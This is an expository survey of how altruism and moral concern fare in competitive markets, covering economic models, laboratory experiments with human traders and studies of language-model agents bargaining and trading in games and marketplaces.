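Traders who are large enough to move prices can help or hurt others by trading more. Lombardi and Tonin (2019), in *On trade in bilateral oligopolies with altruistic and spiteful agents*, studied a market in which a few holders of one good trade with a few holders of another, and the ratio of the total amounts offered sets the price. Offering more helps the other side of the market but takes business from traders on one's own side. Altruism towards the other side therefore encourages trade, while altruism towards one's own side can stop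 it. In one of their examples, each side has two traders, who each give their fellow trader's welfare half the weight of their own. One of the four, A, has a fellow trader, B, who values the other side's good twice as much as A does. B's loss would cancel whatever A gained by offering more, so A offers nothing. B would then get everything the other side offers in return for any amount, however small, and so always wants to offer less, which leaves no trade as the only equilibrium.

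### Buying things that harm outsiders

Pollution is like a public good, except that it harms people instead of benefiting them, so the ego-economy is a poor guide to markets for goods that harm outsiders. A buyer who cares about the harm has a reason to buy less. How much less depends on what happens to the units they don't buy, which *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) examines.

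Suppose people buy a million units of a good, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1 in size, meaning that a 1% fall in price lowers the quantity supplied by 1% and raises the quantity demanded by 1%. One buyer gives up one unit. The price falls by half of one millionth, which nobody notices. But applied to a million units, this tiny fall cuts production by half a unit and draws half a unit of extra purchases from other people. The buyer has given up a whole unit, and output has fallen by half. In general, giving up one unit cuts output by

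supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Kaufmann and colleagues call the lost part dampening. It doesn't shrink as the market grows, because the buyer's effect on the price falls at the same rate as the number of people responding to it rises. If producers can easily expand or contract, supply is very elastic and giving up a unit cuts output by nearly one. If supply is fixed, giving up a unit doesn't change output.

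A buyer who understands this will count only part of the harm. In the garage example, each repair does 8 worth of damage downstream. If the price settles at 4 and both elasticities are 1 there, a driver who stays away prevents only half a repair. A driver who knows this, and who gives the people downstream as much weight as a social planner would, adds 4 to the price and treats the repair as costing 8. If all drivers reason this way, everyone who values a repair at more than 8 gets one, but the true cost of the last repairs is 12, because they cost 4 to carry out and do 8 of damage.

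Kaufmann and colleagues prove that this overconsumption occurs in every competitive equilibrium of their basic model, even when buyers weigh the harm exactly as the planner does. Consumption is still lower than among selfish buyers. If the same buyers produced the good at home, their restraint would not lead others to consume more, so they would count all the harm and choose the right amount.

The outcome can be even worse when buyers choose between a clean and a dirty version of a product. If everyone else buys whichever version is cheaper, the two prices must be equal. A buyer who switches to the clean version then pushes someone else to the dirty one, so total pollution stays the same. Knowing this, even a concerned buyer won't pay extra for the clean version, and the market looks as if everyone were selfish. This outcome is always an equilibrium in their model, and it is the only one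 when the two versions do nearly the same amount of harm.

Regulation also changes how much one buyer's restraint achieves. Concerned buyers have more reason to hold back under a per-unit tax than under a binding cap on total output, because their restraint can reduce output under the tax but only leaves room for other buyers under the cap. The cap can give them more reason than the tax if neither policy covers dirtier foreign producers, because restraint at home then reduces imports more under the cap.

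### "If I refuse, someone else will"

Sellers often use this argument to excuse harmful sales, and the dampening calculation shows how far it is true. If a seller withdraws one unit, the price rises slightly, other sellers fill part of the gap and some buyers drop out. When the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, rivals replace half a unit. If idle garages are ready to work at the going price, they replace the whole unit, so a garage that refuses a dirty job doesn't reduce the number done. A driver in the same town who forgoes a repair does reduce the number of repairs by one.

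But sellers can often change how they do business without giving up the sale. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, studied firms that choose both a price and a level of ethical conduct. Their central result is that more intense competition doesn't change the conduct of such firms, provided that three conditions hold. The firm must care about harm in proportion to the quantity it sells, the cost of behaving well must also grow in proportion to that quantity, and prices must be free to move. The firm then chooses the level of conduct a at which

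αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

In this formula, α is the weight the firm puts on other people's welfare, not the dislike of being behind. When the firm's conduct improves slightly, W′ is the extra good done per unit sold, c′ is the added cost per unit, and φ′ is the loss to the customer. The formula doesn't include the number of rivals or how readily customers switch.

Suppose garages also test exhaust emissions, at a cost of 4 per test. A strict test prevents 8 of harm to the public, but drivers value it 2 less than a lenient one because they may have to fix the car. A garage that becomes strict can keep its customers by lowering its fee by 2. If the owner values harm to others at 30% of its size, strictness is worth 2.4 per test and costs 2, so the owner is strict. If the owner values it at 20%, strictness is worth only 1.6, so the owner is lenient. This holds whether the town has two garages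 or twenty. More rivals make it easier to lose a customer, but they also cut the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel out.

Here the owner's values decide how strict the test is, and the strength of competition doesn't matter. In the ego-economy, by contrast, traders' values didn't matter, because a trader could affect others only through prices and quantities.

The result fails when the garage can't cut its fee. If a regulator fixes the price of a test, a garage can attract drivers only by being lenient, and the more easily drivers switch, the more customers a strict garage loses. Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition then makes conduct worse when customers like the misconduct and better when they dislike it. Doctors who charge regulated fees and whose patients ask for unjustified sick notes are an example of the first case.

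Prices also stop being flexible when they reach cost. If competition has pushed lenient garages' fees down to their cost of about 4, a strict garage would have to charge 2 to keep its customers and would lose 2 on every test. An owner who must break even has to become more lenient or lose the business. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers like the misconduct, extreme competition makes all firms behave as unethically as the least ethical profit-making firm. Even a single profit-making firm entering a market of not-for-profits can have this effect. Workers' and investors' values still matter, because people who accept lower pay or returns from an ethical firm reduce its costs.

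Some evidence from hospitals fits this account. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, which found that not-for-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave financial results more weight in decisions about managers' pay and replacement. This is a sign of pressure on the hospitals' mission, but not a direct measure of how they treated patients.

For AI sellers, much may depend on the limits their principals set. An agent free to adjust its prices could pay for good conduct out of its margin, if its principal accepts the lower profit. Once its margin was gone, an agent ordered never to sell below cost would face the same choice as the strict garage.

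### Following a rule whatever others do

Everyone in the emissions and repair examples cared about consequences. Other people refuse to do what they think is wrong, whether or not refusing changes the total harm. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US consumers to see how common each attitude is. They asked, for instance, what would happen to world fuel consumption if the respondent used 200 gallons less a year. Across eight such questions, 38% expected an effect smaller than their own change, and most of these expected none at all. Another 54% expected an effect equal to their own change.

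The survey also asked what people would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm, both when the reduction would lower the global total and when it wouldn't. Half would pay something in the first case and nothing in the second, while 19% would pay the same in both. Most respondents therefore seem to care about results, but many overlook dampening. The payments were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of how people reason than of how much they would actually pay.

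A buyer who overlooks dampening acts like one who follows a rule, because both count the full harm of each unit they buy. In the repair example, such drivers would add 8 to the price of 4 and have a repair only if they valued it at more than 12, which is the right threshold. Drivers who correctly calculated their own effect used a threshold of 8. So with a single good, ignoring what others will do can lead to a better collective result than taking it into account.

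The rule can backfire when there are two goods. If used clothes are in fixed supply and factories can easily make more new ones, each used coat that one shopper buys leads another shopper to buy a new one. A rule-follower who regards used clothes as harmless buys too many. A shopper who thinks through the consequences buys fewer, knowing that these purchases also lead to new production. Kaufmann and colleagues find that in this setting a mixture of the two types can give a worse outcome than either type alone.

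How competition affects a seller's behavior depends partly on whether the value the seller places on following a rule grows with sales. Suppose a garage owner would pay 100 a year for a clear conscience, however many cars the garage tests. Being strict costs 2 per test, so the owner is strict at 40 tests a year, when the total cost is 80, and lenient at 60, when it is 120. Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition can make such owners more or less strict. New entrants that leave each garage with fewer customers lower the total cost of being strict, while competition that increases each garage's output raises it.

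They also consider sellers who follow Kant's categorical imperative and choose as if every rival would make the same choice. If all sellers do this and every customer buys from one of them, everyone behaves as well as possible, however fierce the competition. A human seller would usually be wrong to assume that rivals will choose the same way, but copies of one AI model with the same instructions might do so.

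The same could be true of buyers. Suppose half of all purchases go through copies of one agent, which jointly cut their orders by one unit and don't buy more when the price falls. Both elasticities are still 1 for the market as a whole, but only the other buyers respond to the lower price, so output falls by 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds of a unit, instead of half a unit.

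## What happened when people with moral concerns traded in laboratory markets?

In theory, traders' values can still affect how they act under competition when a sale harms outsiders, or when one side can still choose how to behave after agreeing on a price. Economists have built both kinds of market in the laboratory and had people trade in them for real money.

### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split 20 euros, and their mouse died if they agreed. A third group traded in a larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013).

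*Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014), which criticises the experiment, gives its main figures. The experiment had 787 participants in Bonn. Of those who decided alone, 46% took the 10 euros, while 72% of sellers in the two-person market were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Prices fell sharply in the larger market. When the choice was morally neutral, Falk and Szech found only small differences between the settings. They concluded that market interaction erodes moral values.

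Breyer and Weimann object that the labels should be swapped because the "individual" condition is more like a real market. A supermarket shopper faces a fixed price and decides alone whether to pay it, as people did in that condition, and few shoppers haggle. Breyer and Weimann also think that the number of mice that died matters more than what people said they would accept. About 48% died in the two-person market, hardly more than the 46% that died when people decided alone.

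Falk and Szech had argued that these death rates are misleadingly close. Both members of a pair must agree, so if 46% of people would take 10 euros, only 46% of 46%, or 21%, of pairs should make a deal. Breyer and Weimann reply that the pair needn't split the money equally, since someone who would accept 4 euros can deal with someone who wants 15. A deal requires at least one person who would accept 10 euros or less, and about 71% of random pairs include one. So if bargaining had no effect on people's attitudes, the death rate could have been anywhere from 21% to 71%, and the observed 48% doesn't show whether bargaining changed those attitudes.

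Their other objection is harder to answer. People in the two-person market bargained, shared responsibility with someone else and played ten rounds, only one of which counted. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to let the mouse die.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of bargaining from those of repetition in an experiment with 666 people in Zurich. The stake was a 60-franc donation, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India, rather than a mouse's life. Pairs in the market version bargained over 20 francs, and if they agreed on a split, the experimenters didn't make the donation. In the non-market version, one member of each pair decided alone which splits to accept. The table shows how many people would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

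| | Decided alone | Bargained |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41% | 42% |
| Ten rounds, using each person's lowest price | 69% | 75% |
| Ten rounds, using each person's median price | 57% | 57% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but playing ten rounds did. Part of that effect arises because Falk and Szech used the lowest price a person accepted in any round, so one low price was enough to make someone who wavered look callous. Among people who decided alone and named the same price in all ten rounds, 41% would take 10 francs or less, the same as in the one-round version. But the median price also fell, so repetition seems to have lowered some people's standards. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have used a moral choice in one round to justify a selfish one in another.

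These results remove most of the support that the two-person market gave to the original conclusion. They don't cover the larger market, where several people competed on each side and prices fell sharply.

### Paying more for a harmless product

The only way to save a mouse in these markets was not to trade. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) gave traders another option, a product that harmed nobody but cost more to make. An earlier paper with the same title, Bartling and Weber (2013), describes the Swiss part of the study, which had 517 participants across all its versions.

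Each basic market had six sellers, five buyers and five outsiders who couldn't trade. Each seller set a price for one product, which could be a harmful one that cost nothing to make but took 60 from an outsider if sold, or a harmless one that cost 10 to make. Either kind was worth 50 to a buyer. The buyers chose in random order from the products still unsold. Participants played 24 rounds but couldn't recognise one another between rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. Selfish traders would have sold only the harmful product, at a price of about zero, and each sale would have taken 10 more from an outsider than the buyer and seller gained together.

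Of the products sold, 44% were harmless, and this share did not decline significantly over time. Buyers paid an average of 2.7 extra for a harmless product in the first six rounds and 4.8 extra in the last six. By the end, buyers and sellers split the additional cost about equally. With the outsiders' losses included, the average sale produced a net gain of about 12, compared with 40 for a harmless sale.

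Bartling and Weber also ran markets with eight sellers instead of six. Prices were lower and sellers kept less of the surplus, but outsiders were no worse off. The harmless product's share was 54%, compared with 44% in the six-seller markets, though this difference could be due to chance. Competition therefore hurt the sellers, much as it had hurt the proposers in the market game of Roth and colleagues, but it did not weaken traders' concern for people outside the deal.

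It is less clear how much harm the buyers prevented. There were six sellers and five buyers, and the buyers almost always bought something, so usually only one product per round went unsold. A buyer who took a harmless product often left a harmful one for a later buyer. Once the sellers had made their offers, the buyers together could change the number of harmful sales by at most one, unless some of them bought nothing. They had more influence on later rounds. Sellers offered fewer harmless products after rounds in which harmless products had made up more of the unsold stock, and more after rounds in which harmless products had sold at a higher premium.

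The traders also differed widely. In the second half of the experiment, 29% of buyers chose a harmless product whenever they could, and 23% never did.

Another group faced the same choices outside a market, with the same amounts of money presented as allocations among three people and no mention of products or prices. They chose the harmless option 54% of the time, compared with 44% for buyers in the basic market, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

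A second study, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, compared Switzerland with China. According to the Tinbergen Institute's 2014 notice of the study, people in the two countries showed the same concern for others when they were outside the market, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets. A test of generosity outside the market would not have shown this difference.

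### Forty-five answers to one question

The experiments with mice and with harmless products suggest different answers about markets and morals, but their designs also differ in many ways. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). Each experiment had a competitive and a non-competitive version and about 400 participants. The organisers assigned all 18,123 participants at random.

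In one design, people earned money for each puzzle they said they had solved, and those in the competitive version also got a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, some people competed for a £10 prize in a task with sliders, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If we randomly picked one person who had faced competition and one who hadn't, the first would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

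The differences between designs were much larger than this average effect. After allowing for sampling error, the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculate that a design picked at random could plausibly give any result from −0.48 to 0.31. Ratings of the designs' quality explained almost none of this variation, and the type of moral behaviour and the type of competition explained about 6%.

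Many of these experiments were contests for a prize or a rank, and 23 of the 45 measured cheating or deception. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence about buyers and sellers who agree on a price. The variation between designs matters more here, because with so much of it no single experiment can establish how competition affects morals in general.

### Good work that no contract can demand

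Concern for a trading partner may also survive competition if the contract is incomplete, meaning it can't specify what each party must do in every relevant situation. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, studied a market with more workers than jobs. Employers bid wages, and each worker who accepted one then chose how much effort to make. Effort was costly for the worker and valuable to the employer, but no contract could require it. Selfish workers would make the least possible effort at any wage, so selfish employers who expected this would pay only what it took to hire someone. The employers in the experiment offered much more than that, and better-paid workers generally made more effort.

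The inequity-aversion formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a careless job is worth 10 to the employer and a careful one is worth 60, taking care costs the worker 10, and unemployed workers will accept a wage of 5. At that wage, a careless job leaves the worker and the employer with 5 each. A careful worker would lose 5 while the employer gained 55, so even fair-minded workers are careless.

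At a wage of 35, a careful job gives the worker and the employer 25 each. A careless job gives the worker 35 and costs the employer 25, a gap of 60. A worker with β = 0.25 gets a utility of 35 − 0.25 × 60 = 20 from the careless job and 25 from the careful one, so that worker prefers to be careful.

An employer who cares only about money may therefore pay the high wage. The high wage earns 25 if the worker is fair-minded and loses 25 if the worker is selfish, while the low wage always earns 5, so the high wage is better on average if more than 60% of workers are fair-minded. Fehr and Schmidt likewise find that people who dislike inequality can lead selfish people to pay more than the competitive wage.

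Competition for the job doesn't push this wage down, because once hired, a worker can reward or punish the employer through the quality of their work. An unemployed worker can offer to do the job for 5, but the employer would expect careless work and turn the offer down.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, found that traders formed long-term relationships when nobody enforced effort or quality. Most trades then began with a private offer, and Brown and colleagues compare the market to "a collection of bilateral trading islands". The two sides shared the gains equally, and traders who received poor work punished it by ending the relationship. Successful relationships had generous pay and high effort from the beginning.

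This pattern disappeared when a third party could enforce the contract. Most trades were one-off deals that began with public offers, and traders didn't care who their partners were. Brown, Falk and Fehr also report in *Contractual Incompleteness and the Nature of Market Interactions* that the side with fewer traders tried to take the whole gain from trade.

High effort in a long relationship isn't good evidence of concern for others, because selfish workers can also have a reason to keep a good job. In the example, a careless worker gains 10 today but loses 20 in every later round if the employer ends the relationship and the next job pays only 5. The threat of dismissal works because the wage is generous, since a worker who could earn as much elsewhere would have nothing to lose. In the last round there are no future wages to lose, so only a fair-minded worker still has a reason to be careful.

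Long-term relationships can enforce high effort even without unemployment. In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), they did so just as well when there were more jobs than workers.

### Did people's preferences change?

Someone who behaves worse under competition may care less about others than before, or may care just as much but face different incentives. Byambadalai, Ma and Wiesen (2023), in *Changing Preferences*, tried to separate these explanations with a structural model, which describes mathematically how people with given preferences would choose. Researchers can then work backwards from people's choices to the preferences that would explain them.

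In this experiment, economists from Boston University, Stanford and Cologne had 361 people, mostly students, play the role of doctors. There were 100 imaginary patients, and each doctor chose a quality of care from 0 to 10. The fee was fixed, so better care reduced the profit per patient. The researchers turned the patients' benefits into a real donation for eye operations. Everyone played eight versions of the game alone, eight against one rival and eight against three. When there were rivals, doctors who offered better care got more patients.

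The model assumes that treating one patient is worth

αbq + p − cq²

to the doctor. Here q is quality, bq is the patient's benefit, p is the fee and cq² is the cost. The weight a doctor gives to the patient's benefit is α, which in this formula measures altruism rather than dislike of being behind. A doctor without rivals does best by choosing q = αb/2c, so the researchers can calculate α from the chosen quality as 2cq/b.

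In one version, p was 10, c was 0.1 and b was 1. Doctors without rivals chose an average quality of 3.7, which implies an average α of about 0.75. With one rival, average quality rose to 7.1. Better care now also attracted more patients, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect greater concern for them. A doctor who still had an α of 0.75 and whose rival offered 7.1 would do best by choosing 9. If doctors respond to their incentives as the model assumes, the lower average of 7.1 implies that they had become less altruistic.

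Average quality across all eight versions was 4.31 with one doctor, 8.02 with two and 8.35 with four. Estimated altruism fell with each increase in the number of doctors. Byambadalai and colleagues conclude that competition made people care less about patients, but that the incentive to attract patients raised quality by more than the loss of altruism lowered it.

Quality clearly rose, but it is less certain that altruism fell. In the version just described, a completely selfish doctor facing a rival at 7.1 would choose 8, so the average doctor provided worse care than a selfish one would have. The model can fit this only with a negative α, as if doctors would pay to make their patients worse off. Average estimated altruism is below zero in 15 of the 16 competitive cases.

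Doctors may have underestimated how many patients better care would attract. The model excludes such mistakes because it assumes that everyone responds optimally to how others play. Byambadalai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this assumption with their data. They also speculate that people paid less attention to the patients because they had to think about a rival. If so, competition may have affected people's attention more than their values.

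Buyers in the harmless-product market had an easier decision, since they could see the offers and didn't have to predict a rival's choice. Bartling and Weber's estimates imply that the average buyer valued preventing an outsider's loss of 60 at about 5.3 in the basic market and 6.3 in the market with more sellers. People who made the same choices outside a market valued it at about 7.4. So buyers gave the outsider's loss somewhat less weight than people did in the non-market setting, but adding sellers didn't reduce that weight. These figures compare different groups of people, and can't show whether anyone's values changed permanently.

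### Which features let concern show?

Buyers can act on a moral concern only if they know which products are harmful. In two further versions of their market, Bartling and Weber hid this information unless a buyer asked for it. Buyers asked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost 1 unit. Those who didn't ask usually bought harmful products. Even so, the share of harmless products was about 40% in both versions, only slightly below the 44% in the basic market. Concern for outsiders can therefore survive some lack of information if buyers can cheaply find out which products are harmful.

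Discussing the issue publicly may also help. According to the news service idw, later experiments at the University of Zurich, with close to 2,500 people in 187 markets, found that public discussion before a purchase led to more socially responsible behaviour, even at a personal cost.

Competition can let buyers reward good conduct by giving them a choice of suppliers. Pigors and Rockenbach (2015), in *Consumer Social Responsibility*, found that responsible production reduced a monopolist's profit. But when suppliers competed, those with responsible products earned significantly more than the others, as long as their prices weren't too high.

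Repeated dealing protects people who can respond to bad treatment, as when an employer stops hiring a careless worker or a worker puts in less effort for a low wage. But the leprosy patient in India had no part in the bargaining, and people became more willing to give up the donation when they made the decision ten times instead of once. The outsiders in Bartling and Weber's markets had no power over the traders either. They kept their 60 only if a seller made a harmless product and a buyer chose it, or if a buyer bought nothing.

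## Do the dispositions of trained models show when they trade?

The people in these laboratory markets already had some degree of concern for others, which some experimenters measured by having another group make the same choices outside a market. Researchers can do the same with language models. Outside markets, many models divide money more evenly than people do, although some recent ones hardly ever cooperate. It is harder to tell what happens to this fairness in a market, because most researchers who have run markets of AI agents told the agents to get the best deal they could.

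### Sharing and bargaining outside a market

For *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues had open-weight models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters, play the dictator game. The models usually offered the other player close to half the money, well above the 10 to 25% that people give on average. Using Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the researchers estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are.

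The even splits depended on how the researchers described the task. When they hid its social side, the models kept more for themselves. Even presenting the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources could change the result, so a model might also share less when its prompt describes a sale. Giving a model a persona had less effect. The models' written reasoning often drew on published economics, so they may have shared partly because they recognised a famous experiment.

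Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money, compared with an average of about 40% for people. OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less. Affonso also used the Nash demand game, in which two players claim shares at the same time and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest claimed more. A low claim could come from generosity, but it also reduces the risk of getting nothing.

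### Differences between developers and generations

The developers differed most in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. An altruist who values the other player's points at more than two thirds of their own would always cooperate. An inequity-averse player with a β above 0.4 would cooperate with someone they expected to cooperate, but not with someone they expected to defect.

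Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed greatly between model generations. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A business that moved its agent to a newer model could therefore change the agent's disposition without meaning to.

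Most of these games had several rounds, so a selfish player might cooperate early to encourage the other player to do the same. That reason disappears in the last round, which is in effect a one-shot dilemma between players who know each other's record.

| Model | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% |

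Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Several recent models therefore defect when the other player can no longer respond, and the Gemini models' high overall cooperation rate looks more like strategy than concern for the other player. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned about the end of the game.

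Older models were more cooperative in true one-shot games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 earlier comparisons of models with people. In one, by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. In another, on the ultimatum game, models that were better at reasoning played closer to the prediction for selfish players.

Affonso found that when models from different developers played each other, their demands in bargaining games stayed between 32 and 51%, however often they cooperated in dilemmas. So we can't predict how hard an agent will bargain, or what prices it will ask for, from how often it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma.

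### A market for office workers' belongings

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent and gave each person a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

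Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, but only to collect data. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

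In the all-Opus version, the bicycle's seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55 and they agreed to split the difference. This isn't necessarily fair, because the price depends on where each side starts. If the seller had asked for $95, splitting the difference would have given a price of $75 instead of $65. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that final agreements also depended heavily on opening offers when agents negotiated over several issues at once. The agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal.

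The gap between Opus and Haiku looks like a difference in bargaining skill, since Anthropic assigned the models at random and both worked from the same interviews. The models may also differ in disposition. In Affonso's dilemmas, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for its two Haiku models. If the same was true of the two models in Project Deal, the more cooperative one got the better prices, which makes the result more surprising.

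The owners with worse deals hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The fairness ratings are also only weak evidence that the agents shared the surplus evenly, since people rating a deal usually can't know how much the other side would have paid or accepted.

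Some participants asked for a friendly agent, including one who wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Others asked for an aggressive one. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. They also had no statistically significant effect on the prices sellers got, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

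Dispositions may still have an effect. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, and those who chose an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways, such as in what they owned. With only 69 people, the study could also easily have missed an effect of a dollar or two. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

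### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, came out in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded the book for them. To test how well the agents understood their owners' tastes, Anthropic also had each person rank ten books. The agents' rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners' did, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

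Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and that the agents traded well with what they knew. This lack of information also limits what a considerate agent can do. An agent that wanted everyone to get a book they liked had only a rough idea of its own owner's taste, and would have had to learn everyone else's from agents that were just as poorly informed.

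Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model again affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, agents told to be tough and show no mercy did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home.

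Those concessions are the clearest sign in either experiment that agents gave something up to help others in a market, though their owners were the ones who got the less appealing books. The concessions may not have come from the agents' own values. Anthropic wanted everyone to take home a book they would enjoy, so an agent that knew this could have made the same concession just to do what the organisers wanted.

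### Fifteen thousand negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more uniform test with GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five models, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 25 buyer-seller pairings and 15,000 negotiations.

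Each agent knew the most it could pay or the least it could accept, but not the other side's limit. The agents had a surplus to share in 400 of the listings, but in the other 200 the seller needed more than the buyer could pay. The seller posted a price, and the two agents then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds.

The model that captured the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It asked for far more than its limit and then came down in measured steps. Bergemann and colleagues see this as a form of price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they will pay. Suppose a seller would accept 60, one buyer would pay up to 90 and another up to 150. If the seller starts at 200 and comes down slowly, it might sell to the first buyer for 85 and to the second for 130, whereas if it starts at 80, it can't get more than 80 from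 either.

When a buyer raises its offers quickly, the seller learns that the buyer can pay more. The most accommodating buyers in the tournament got the smallest share of the surplus, as generous buyers would. But they also closed the fewest deals, which generosity doesn't explain, because a buyer who cared about the seller would have an additional reason to close any deal that benefited both. The accommodating buyers' poor results therefore look more like weak bargaining than kindness.

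The instructions also limit what the tournament can show about values. Every agent's prompt told it to maximise its own gain and recommended aggressive opening offers. The results therefore show how well five models followed this advice rather than how they would have bargained without it.

Other negotiation studies also find large differences in skill. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models realised more of the available surplus and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off. In *PieArena* (2026), a frontier agent did at least as well as trained business students on cases from a business school's negotiation courses.

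### How a double auction works

A negotiation involves two traders, while a double auction lets many buyers and sellers trade the same good. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask. If these are $1.80 and $2.30, a buyer can bid $1.90 and wait for a seller to accept, or pay $2.30 and trade immediately. A seller can ask $2.20 and wait for a buyer, or accept $1.80 and trade immediately. Most of the world's stock exchanges work roughly like this.

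In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people in such a market can find the competitive price even though each knows only their own limit. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of his experiments with AI agents. Eleven buyers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had the same range of limits. Supply equals demand at $2, with six trades. The six buyers with the highest limits and the six sellers with the lowest can gain $7.50 between them.

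Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each model. The agents' goal was to maximise profit. They could see all earlier offers, and each could trade once per round for five rounds. The table compares the models with Smith's human traders by how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Distance from $2, round 1 | Distance from $2, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
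|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Only the markets with GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the competitive price, and even those stayed further from it than the markets with people did. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without closing the gap between buyers and sellers. In the last round, they left about $2.50 of the possible $7.50 unclaimed.

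This result reflects poor judgement about when to settle, together with rules that let agents improve their offers by tiny amounts and ended each round after at most 300 turns. It does not show selfishness, because a selfish buyer with a limit of $3.25 should pay $2.30 rather than not trade. By holding out for another cent, the agents hurt themselves as well as the other side.

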